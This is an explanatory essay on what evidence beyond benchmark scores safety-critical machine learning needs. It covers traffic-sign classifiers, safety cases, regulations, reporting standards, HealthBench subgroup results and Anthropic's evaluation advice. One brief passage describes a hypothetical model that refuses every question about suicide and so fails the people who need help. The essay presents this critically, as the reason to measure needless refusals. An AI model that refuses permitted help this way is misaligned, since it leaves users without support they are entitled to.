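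The 208,884 verification images show only three human figures, all in the simulator that produced the training data. They provide good evidence about new figures in that simulator but little about real people. Borg and colleagues write that SMIRK "shall never be used in a real vehicle", partly because their industrial partners feared liability. They conclude that the safety case is large even for such a restricted domain. For a car in city traffic, the evidence on data and deployment would change most.

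### German images for British roads

ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI in road vehicles, requires teams to trace every data requirement to a safety requirement and to look for dataset flaws that could lead to a violation. Hawkins, who also led the work on AMLAS, illustrates this in the worked example that supplied the stop-sign limits and the 0.90 threshold. His team has about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes and wants to use them for a vehicle in Britain. He does not name the dataset, but the numbers match GTSRB.

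| Data requirement | Result of the first check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera took them | Argue that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| All signs are found on UK roads | Some signs are not used in Britain | Remove them |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Human labellers can make mistakes | Train the labellers and check random samples |
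| Equal numbers of images for each sign in the UK regulations | Too few wildlife warnings, too many speed limits | Merge the wildlife signs into one class and discard some speed-limit images |
| Images cover each viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Too few images with heavy rain | Add artificial rain, fog and glare |

The second, fourth and fifth checks failed. The first passed only by argument, and whether the third passes depends on how many labels the team samples.

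Removing the German signs satisfies the second requirement as written, because every remaining sign exists in Britain, but it doesn't add the missing British signs. If the dataset is GTSRB, it has no sign for 40, a common speed limit on British roads. The fourth requirement covers every sign in the UK regulations, so checking the dataset against it should have exposed this gap. Instead, the repair balances only the classes already in the dataset. To meet the fourth requirement, the team would have to film in Britain. Merging the wildlife signs is harmless if the car responds to deer and cattle in the same way, and the team should state that assumption.

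Adding artificial rain is the weakest fix. Hawkins uses a generative model for rain and glare and simple mathematics for fog, and has people inspect a sample of the results. An image can look right to a person and still lack what makes real rain difficult for a network, such as drops on the lens. The independent verifiers also alter images artificially where they cannot get real ones. If their rain resembles the developers' rain, the model can pass without ever processing an image of real rain. With a few hundred real photographs taken in heavy rain, the team could compare the model's error rates on real and artificial rain.

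The number of combinations is also a problem. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, with three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, give 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes. That is more than the number of images, although some combinations cannot occur in practice. Hawkins also sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If the images come in tracks, as in GTSRB, he would have to set aside whole tracks to avoid leakage.

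In the verification, the chosen model reached the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale of the software that added the haze. The example does not convert this level into metres of visibility, which the vehicle's designers need to know. AMLAS warns that robustness results have little value until someone translates them into terms that matter on the road. These repairs are enough to continue development but would not justify driving in Britain. Hawkins presents his example as a single pass through a process that would normally take many.

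### The order of further evidence

After a benchmark, teams usually run the cheapest and safest tests first, so that they can reject bad designs before putting anyone at risk.

The first evidence to add is data from the place where the system will operate, collected with the sensor it will use. A car maker films stop signs with the production camera, in its final position behind the windscreen, on roads in the countries where it will sell the car. A hospital tests a sepsis alarm on its own past patients. Such data removes doubt about whether the benchmark resembles the operating domain, and it can supply the 3,000 or so different stop signs that a claim of 1 in 1,000 requires.

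Closed-loop simulation removes much of the doubt about errors that build up as the car moves. It also lets the team test situations too dangerous for a real road, such as a stop sign that comes into view 20 metres ahead. But the results may depend on the simulator. Borg and colleagues report from earlier work that very similar scenarios gave considerably different results in two industrial simulators. To check for this, a team can repeat its critical scenarios in a second simulator and a few of them on a test track.

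Next, the prototype runs silently in real vehicles. It receives live images and records what it would have done, while a driver or the existing system stays in control. This shows whether the software runs fast enough on the car's own computer and how many false alarms it raises on an ordinary day. It also tests the prototype on the real mix of signs and weather instead of the mix the test designers guessed. OpenAI's replay of past conversations serves a similar purpose for chatbots.

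Teams usually look for failures in a silent run by examining the moments when the prototype and the existing system disagree, which leaves out the signs that both miss. If half of the prototype's misses fall on such signs, the measured miss rate will be half the true one, so people also have to review a random sample of the drives. A silent run is still an open-loop test because the prototype controls nothing.

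In supervised trials, the prototype controls a real car and a trained person can overrule it. These trials show whether the car behaves as it did in simulation and how people respond to it. They are safe only if the supervisor can really intervene. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article mainly about systems built on language models, describes "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is present but lacks the time, evidence or authority to change the outcome. It suggests measuring, among other things, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. On a test track, an instructor could feed the car a false speed limit and time the supervisor's reaction. The team should count every takeover as a failure unless an analysis shows that the car would have been safe without it.

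Monitoring in service covers the remaining risks, mainly very rare failures and changes after release. If 10,000 cars each meet 20 stop signs a day, a failure that happens once in a million signs will occur about every five days. No earlier test could have found it reliably, and the company will learn of it only if it has arranged for drivers' interventions, monitor alarms and accident reports to reach the engineers. Kasneci and Kasneci propose tracking the gap between benchmark performance and the rate of incidents in use, as well as how often an update makes a system worse. The team also has to decide in advance which earlier tests an update must pass again.

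### What the rules say about test data

The rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices differ in how precisely they specify this evidence. For cars, ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, for example because a camera system recognises pedestrians poorly at dusk. Under this standard, verification tests whether the system copes with known hazardous scenarios, and validation searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely they are. A benchmark consists of known cases, so it can contribute to verification but hardly to validation. Borg and colleagues point out that standards of this kind leave it to each company to decide how to collect the evidence and to argue that it is enough.

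In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and evaluate the trained model on test data independent of the data used to build it. The paper is guidance and covers systems that assist or work with people. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for AI.

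In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. One of them defines independence more concretely than the other rules discussed here. Developers should consider every way training and test data might depend on each other, including through shared patients, equipment and sites. GTSRB's official split is only partly independent by that measure, because its training and test images came from the same series of drives. The principles are not legally binding, but they indicate what FDA reviewers are likely to ask.

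Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding but much less specific. It requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it sets no threshold. The provider must state the accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place where people will use the system. The Act's definition of testing data mentions independence but does not require outsiders to collect the data.

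According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15 will not directly bind the maker of a stop-sign classifier, because cars and aircraft have their own EU legislation.

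None of these rules treats a score on a public dataset as sufficient evidence. They give no general figure for how much more evidence is enough, so the manufacturer and whoever reviews its argument have to judge that.

### Can a safety case mislead?

Kasneci and Kasneci propose replacing or extending benchmark-only evaluations with safety cases. They use "evaluation deception" to describe a valid result on a narrow test that people take as evidence of general safety. Their safety case would keep the benchmark result and add adversarial tests, tests of long interactions, studies of how people use the system, its incident record, a statement of the remaining risks and access for auditors. The article offers no new data showing that such a case prevents harm. They argue mainly that a score leaves out most of what determines harm, which agrees with the evidence from steering networks and hospital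 models.

Safety cases have failed too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, drawn up over the preceding years with an independent adviser, had not dealt with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the work suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook evidence against it.

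Borg and colleagues reported that SMIRK with its safety cage met a requirement that it failed as written. The requirement is that in 99% of runs of five images, the system misses a pedestrian in no more than one image, so at most 1% of runs may contain two or more misses. The measured rate was 2.3%, which passed only because the test report used a limit of 3%. This was reported even though specialists from several companies had formally inspected the requirements, a separate team had done the verification, and the paper had been peer reviewed.

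An outsider can find this discrepancy only because the project published the requirement, the limit and the counts. If it had published only its average precision of 0.988, an outsider could not have noticed the wrong limit or the construction worker. This is a reason to use a safety case, provided that someone is assigned to look for flaws in it. Haddon-Cave also recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. For the stop-sign car, the manufacturer could give an independent engineer the full safety case and the raw results, and ask them to find a stop sign that the car will drive past.

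## How should the result be reported?

Most readers never see the raw results of a benchmark test. They see an abstract, a product page or one line in a safety case, and the wording largely determines what they think the test showed. A defensible claim has roughly this form:

> We tested version v of the component under [conditions tested]. It failed on k of the n signs in [dataset version and split], an observed failure rate of k/n per sign (95% interval a to b). We did not test it under [conditions not tested].

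The report should state which version of the model was tested, because a retrained network can get the same score and behave differently. It should also describe the set-up around the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can shift a model's score on coding tests by more than the few points that often separate the top models. For a sign classifier, the set-up includes the software that resizes the images and any compression used to fit the network onto the car's computer.

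### An observed rate or a probability?

"The network misclassified 0.5% of the test images" describes a past result, and it stays true even if the test images are unlike those from the car. "The network has a 0.5% probability of misreading a sign" is a prediction about untested signs. It holds only if those signs resemble the test signs, the test labels are correct, the car's camera produces similar images, and the error rate per image equals the error rate per sign.

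Reporting the result as a probability may also lead a safety engineer to multiply it by the failure rate of another component, such as the map, as if the two components failed independently.

The interval covers more than the observed rate, because it applies to other signs drawn in the same way. The author should therefore state what counted as an independent trial. After a perfect result, the author should report "no errors on 421 signs, with a 95% upper bound of 0.71% per sign", never "a failure rate of zero". A safety case eventually needs a probability of failure in use, but the team has to derive it from data collected where the car will drive.

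### A typical abstract, rewritten

The abstract in the left column below is invented but typical. The rewritten version uses details that its authors would know, which are also invented.

| Original | Rewritten | What the change prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable traffic sign recognition is essential to the safety of autonomous vehicles. | A car that reads traffic signs needs one component to find each sign and another to name it. | Mistaking the study for a test of the whole task |
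| We present a compact neural network for this task and validate it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. | We tested version 1.2 of a compact network for naming signs on cropped daytime images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. | Reading "validate" as proof of fitness for use, or applying the result to a later version |
| The network achieves an accuracy of 99.5%, surpassing human performance. | It misclassified 63 of the 12,630 official test images (0.50%). Of 300 other signs that we set aside before development, it misread two (0.67% per sign, 95% interval 0.08% to 2.4%). It read all seven stop signs among them correctly, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%. | Counting images as separate signs, applying the average to stop signs, or concluding that the network reads signs better than drivers do |
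| It is also robust to rain. | With simulated rain at the heaviest of three levels, it misclassified 6.8% of the official test images. | Relying on the network in real rain |
| These results show that the network is suitable for autonomous vehicles. | We did not test it in real rain, at night, on other types of sign, with a production camera or in a moving car. The results justify testing it next on images from the intended vehicle. | Skipping the tests that remain |

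The new version is under 150 words, which fits most journals' limits. A sign counts as misread if the network gets more than half of its 30 images wrong. This count required setting aside 300 tracks from the training images, because the published test set does not show which images belong to the same sign.

The comparison with people was removed because the GTSRB study did not measure how well drivers read signs. An author who wants to keep it could write that 32 people averaged 98.84% accuracy on similar cropped images.

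Authors who don't want to report the 35% figure can cite other evidence that modern networks do better. They can also write that the test contained too few stop signs to estimate a failure rate, which is just as accurate and less alarming.

### What the full report should contain

An abstract is too short to include everything a reader needs to check the claim. The table lists what the full report should include, with example entries for the same invented network.

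| Item | Entry for the sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Naming signs for a car that drives in Germany in daylight |
| Differences between dataset and operating domain | Different camera; no night images; people drew the crops, whereas in the car a detector will |
| Split method | By physical sign, with 300 tracks chosen at random |
| Independent units | 300 signs, not 9,000 images, all from about ten hours of video |
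| Results by condition | Errors without rain and at each level of simulated rain |
| Results by severity | Number of errors that would make the car drive too fast or fail to stop |
| Thresholds | Reject answers below 0.90 confidence; fixed on the tuning data before the final run |
| All runs made | 41 versions compared on the tuning data; one run on each test set |
| Known failures | Pictures of both misread signs, one overexposed and one partly covered by a sticker |
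| Code | Exact code version, trained network, and a list of the tracks in each set |

The entry on runs is the hardest for an outsider to verify, and it affects how far readers can trust the score. If the authors had compared all 41 versions on the test set and kept the best, the same 0.50% would probably underestimate the true error rate.

### Checklists that already exist

Several published checklists cover parts of this table. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets to accompany datasets. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short documents to accompany trained models. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for research in any field that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Medicine has its own checklists, including TRIPOD+AI (2024) for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or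 outcome, and STARD-AI (2025) for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease.

| Checklist | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Intended and unsuitable uses, results by group or condition, decision thresholds | Leakage; the number of versions tried |
| Datasheets for datasets | How people collected and labelled the data, known errors, links between items, recommended splits, plans for upkeep | The performance of any model |
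| REFORMS | The population the claim concerns, why the data represent it, exclusions, leakage, uncertainty | The severity of errors; papers that only propose a method |
| TRIPOD+AI | Patients, sample size, missing data, differences between development and evaluation data, performance with intervals | Whether using the model helps patients |
| STARD-AI | How the dataset was built, which cut-offs the authors chose in advance, results against a reference diagnosis | What doctors do with the result |

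None of the five requires authors to trace a metric back to a hazard, which is done in a safety case. Kapoor and Narayanan note that model cards and the other checklists they looked at do not address leakage, and they suspect this partly explains why it is so common. REFORMS, which they also worked on, has a separate module on leakage.

Even detailed checklists can omit what a reader needs to find leakage. The 26-item *Checklist for Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* requires the numbers of patients, studies and exams. But its panel of 11 experts rejected an item that would have required either a list of the images in each split or the random seed used to create the splits. Without one of these, an outsider cannot check whether the same patient appears in more than one split.

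Neither the REFORMS checklist nor that of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, fully covers a typical GTSRB paper. REFORMS excludes papers that propose a better method, as a typical GTSRB paper does, though Kapoor and colleagues write that parts of it may still be useful for such papers. They also note that the NeurIPS checklist has no question about the population a claim concerns, because methods research often aims only to improve a benchmark score. This omission is reasonable unless the paper also claims that its network suits autonomous vehicles. That is a claim about road signs in general, so the authors should then answer three of the REFORMS items: which population the claim concerns, where the data came from, and why those data represent that population.

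### Do authors follow them?

The evidence comes mostly from medicine, and it is poor. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies that use language models to summarise medical texts, draws on a review of 216 publications. Of these, 211 referred to no reporting standard, and 192 had a high risk of bias, mainly because they did not properly document the prompts, the model version or the evaluation. The number at high risk of bias suggests that few of the 211 reported everything necessary, which they could have done without naming a standard.

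In a 2022 review, Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked 152 studies of clinical prediction models against the original TRIPOD reporting checklist. The median study reported about 39% of the items. Model cards have similar gaps. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that authors filled in the training section most often. The sections on evaluation and limitations were among those most often left empty.

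These studies show that publishing a checklist is not enough. Journals can require authors to submit the completed checklist with the paper, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, so that reviewers can see the gaps before publication.

### An average that hides the urgent cases

HealthBench shows why a report needs results by condition. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2025 to test how well language models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 clinician-written criteria for grading the answers (Liu and Liu, 2025, *Dissecting HealthBench*), but companies usually quote one overall score.

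*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (*BMJ Mental Health*, 2026) looked at mental health separately and identified 332 conversations on the subject. In a stratified random sample of 500 HealthBench conversations, the tested systems' mental-health scores differed from their overall scores by −0.034 to +0.047.

Those gaps are modest on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance could explain much of them. If individual conversation scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over all 332 conversations would still have a margin of error of about ±0.03. The finding about what those conversations contain is stronger.

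| Topic | Share of mental-health conversations | Approximate number | Upper bound on failures if a model handled all of them well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 | 3.3% |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 | 18% |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 | 45% |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 | 63% |

The last column applies the 95% bound from the traffic-sign calculations and treats each conversation as a pass or a failure, which is simpler than HealthBench's own grading. A model that handled all 15 suicidal crises well could still fail in almost one in five such crises. The overall score would also barely change if the model fell from full marks to zero on all 15, because the average over 5,000 conversations would drop by only 0.003.

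The paper recommends that benchmark reports state how many cases each domain contributes, give results by subgroup and type of failure, compare the model with human experts, and repeat the analysis when the model or the grading system changes. *Mindbench.ai* also objects that most of the clinicians who scored the mental-health cases were not mental-health specialists. A separate mental-health score would therefore still depend on the judgement of clinicians from other fields.

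### Anthropic's recommendations

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which gives advice on testing whether a language model causes or contributes to harm. It opens by explaining that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The second wording prompts readers to ask which tests were used and how much better the model scored.

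Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists the three steps that Anthropic puts first: developers should define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise. They should also document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

A report should give the grader's own error rates next to the score, because grading errors change the measured failure rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and an AI grader misses 20% of those answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The measured failure rate is then about 1.8%, nearly twice the true rate.

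Anthropic also recommends simulated conversations in which a second model plays the user. According to Business Standard, a model fails the whole conversation if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This rule is sensible because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm, but it means the report needs to say whether a failure rate counts answers or conversations. A model that fails on 1% of its answers, independently, fails in almost 10% of ten-answer conversations. If one report gave only the 1% and another only the 10%, a reader could conclude that the first model was ten times safer, even if the two models were identical.

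A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that only counts refusals, but it would fail to help people who need it. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure harmful answers and unnecessary refusals separately, much as a report on a sign monitor should include both its catch rate and its false alarms.

An earlier document for grant applicants, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, gives rough minimum sizes of 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. If a model fails on none of them, the upper bounds on its failure rate are 3% and 0.3%. Samples of this size are adequate for comparing models but far too small to rule out a rare, severe failure. The document also requires applicants to report results by severity, and warns against testing through the API when the claim concerns a consumer chatbot.

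A developer can give good advice and still write poor reports. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually fail to explain why their results mean that a model is safe to release, when those results often look like signs of strong capability.

### Who keeps the benchmark up to date?

The claim should include the dataset version, partly because the dataset may no longer be maintained. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks for generative AI, covering subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none, although they knew that test items leak into training data and that the meaning of harm changes.

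The developers had little incentive to do the work. They often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put his on Hugging Face, presented it at a conference, and never learned whether other companies had adopted it. Those in industry evaluated their own products with user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), not with published benchmarks. One interviewee saw publishing safety benchmarks partly as public relations, and another feared that the benchmarks give developers "a false sense" of safety.

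Li and colleagues recruited five people through their own contacts and social media, and they acknowledge that this sample cannot represent the field. The study does explain how an outdated benchmark can stay in use. Benchmarks lack the version numbers and notices that software libraries use to warn users when a release is obsolete. Only one developer in the study updates his benchmark, and he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes.

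An author who uses someone else's benchmark can partly make up for this by reporting when the data were collected and what has changed since. For GTSRB, that means stating that the pictures date from 2010 and checking whether Germany has since introduced or redesigned any signs that the car must read. Benchmark developers can help by publishing a maintenance plan. *PsychiatryBench*, a test of language models in psychiatry, promises periodic updates as diagnostic criteria change and describes the benchmark as "not a standalone certification of clinical readiness".

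### Does anyone read the caveats?

Few people read long lists of limitations. Headlines and sales brochures repeat the score but leave the limitations out. Some caveats also protect authors more than users. For example, the warning against using SMIRK in a real vehicle was partly due to fear of liability.

The objection is valid for vague caveats. "Performance may vary in practice" is always true and doesn't help readers decide what to do, though it can still help a company in court. A specific caveat such as "We did not test it at night" is more useful, because a car maker can respond by collecting night images or keeping the function switched off after dark. If a limit would change what a user does, the report should state it in the same sentence as the score or the next one, so that anyone who quotes the score has to leave the limit out deliberately.

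Authors can also replace a caveat with a testable assumption. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that AI developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A sign team that writes "results may not transfer to other cameras" leaves the reader to find out whether they do. If it writes "we assume that the production camera causes no more errors than the benchmark's camera, and on 200 signs filmed with both we found no difference", a reviewer can ask for the 200 results and judge whether they are enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. Stating a rate, a unit and the conditions would be a first step towards such claims.

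Reviewers can ask for this information themselves. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist writing about AI safety tests, suggests two questions from her time as a student: what did the researchers actually measure, and which claims does that support? A reviewer who asked these about the invented abstract would quickly see that its results don't support "suitable for autonomous vehicles". Journals can add such questions to the review form. After a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, *Structured peer review* recommended eight standard questions, two for each main section of a paper. For papers on safety-critical components, an editor could add one question about the number of independent units and another about how often the authors used the test set.

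Buyers can ask for more than reviewers can, because they can refuse to pay. A car maker can require the supplier's result for every test image, so that its engineers can count errors by sign and by severity. It can also film 600 stop signs with its own camera and run the supplier's network on the footage. If the network reads every sign correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.5% per sign. If it misreads one sign in 20, the test will produce about 30 errors.

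When the evidence is too sensitive to publish, an outside evaluator can examine it for everyone else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the firms they assess, which removes one conflict of interest. However, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, the companies still have more power than the evaluators. A buyer who relies on such an assessment should ask who paid for it, what the evaluators could not see, and whether the company could stop them from publishing.
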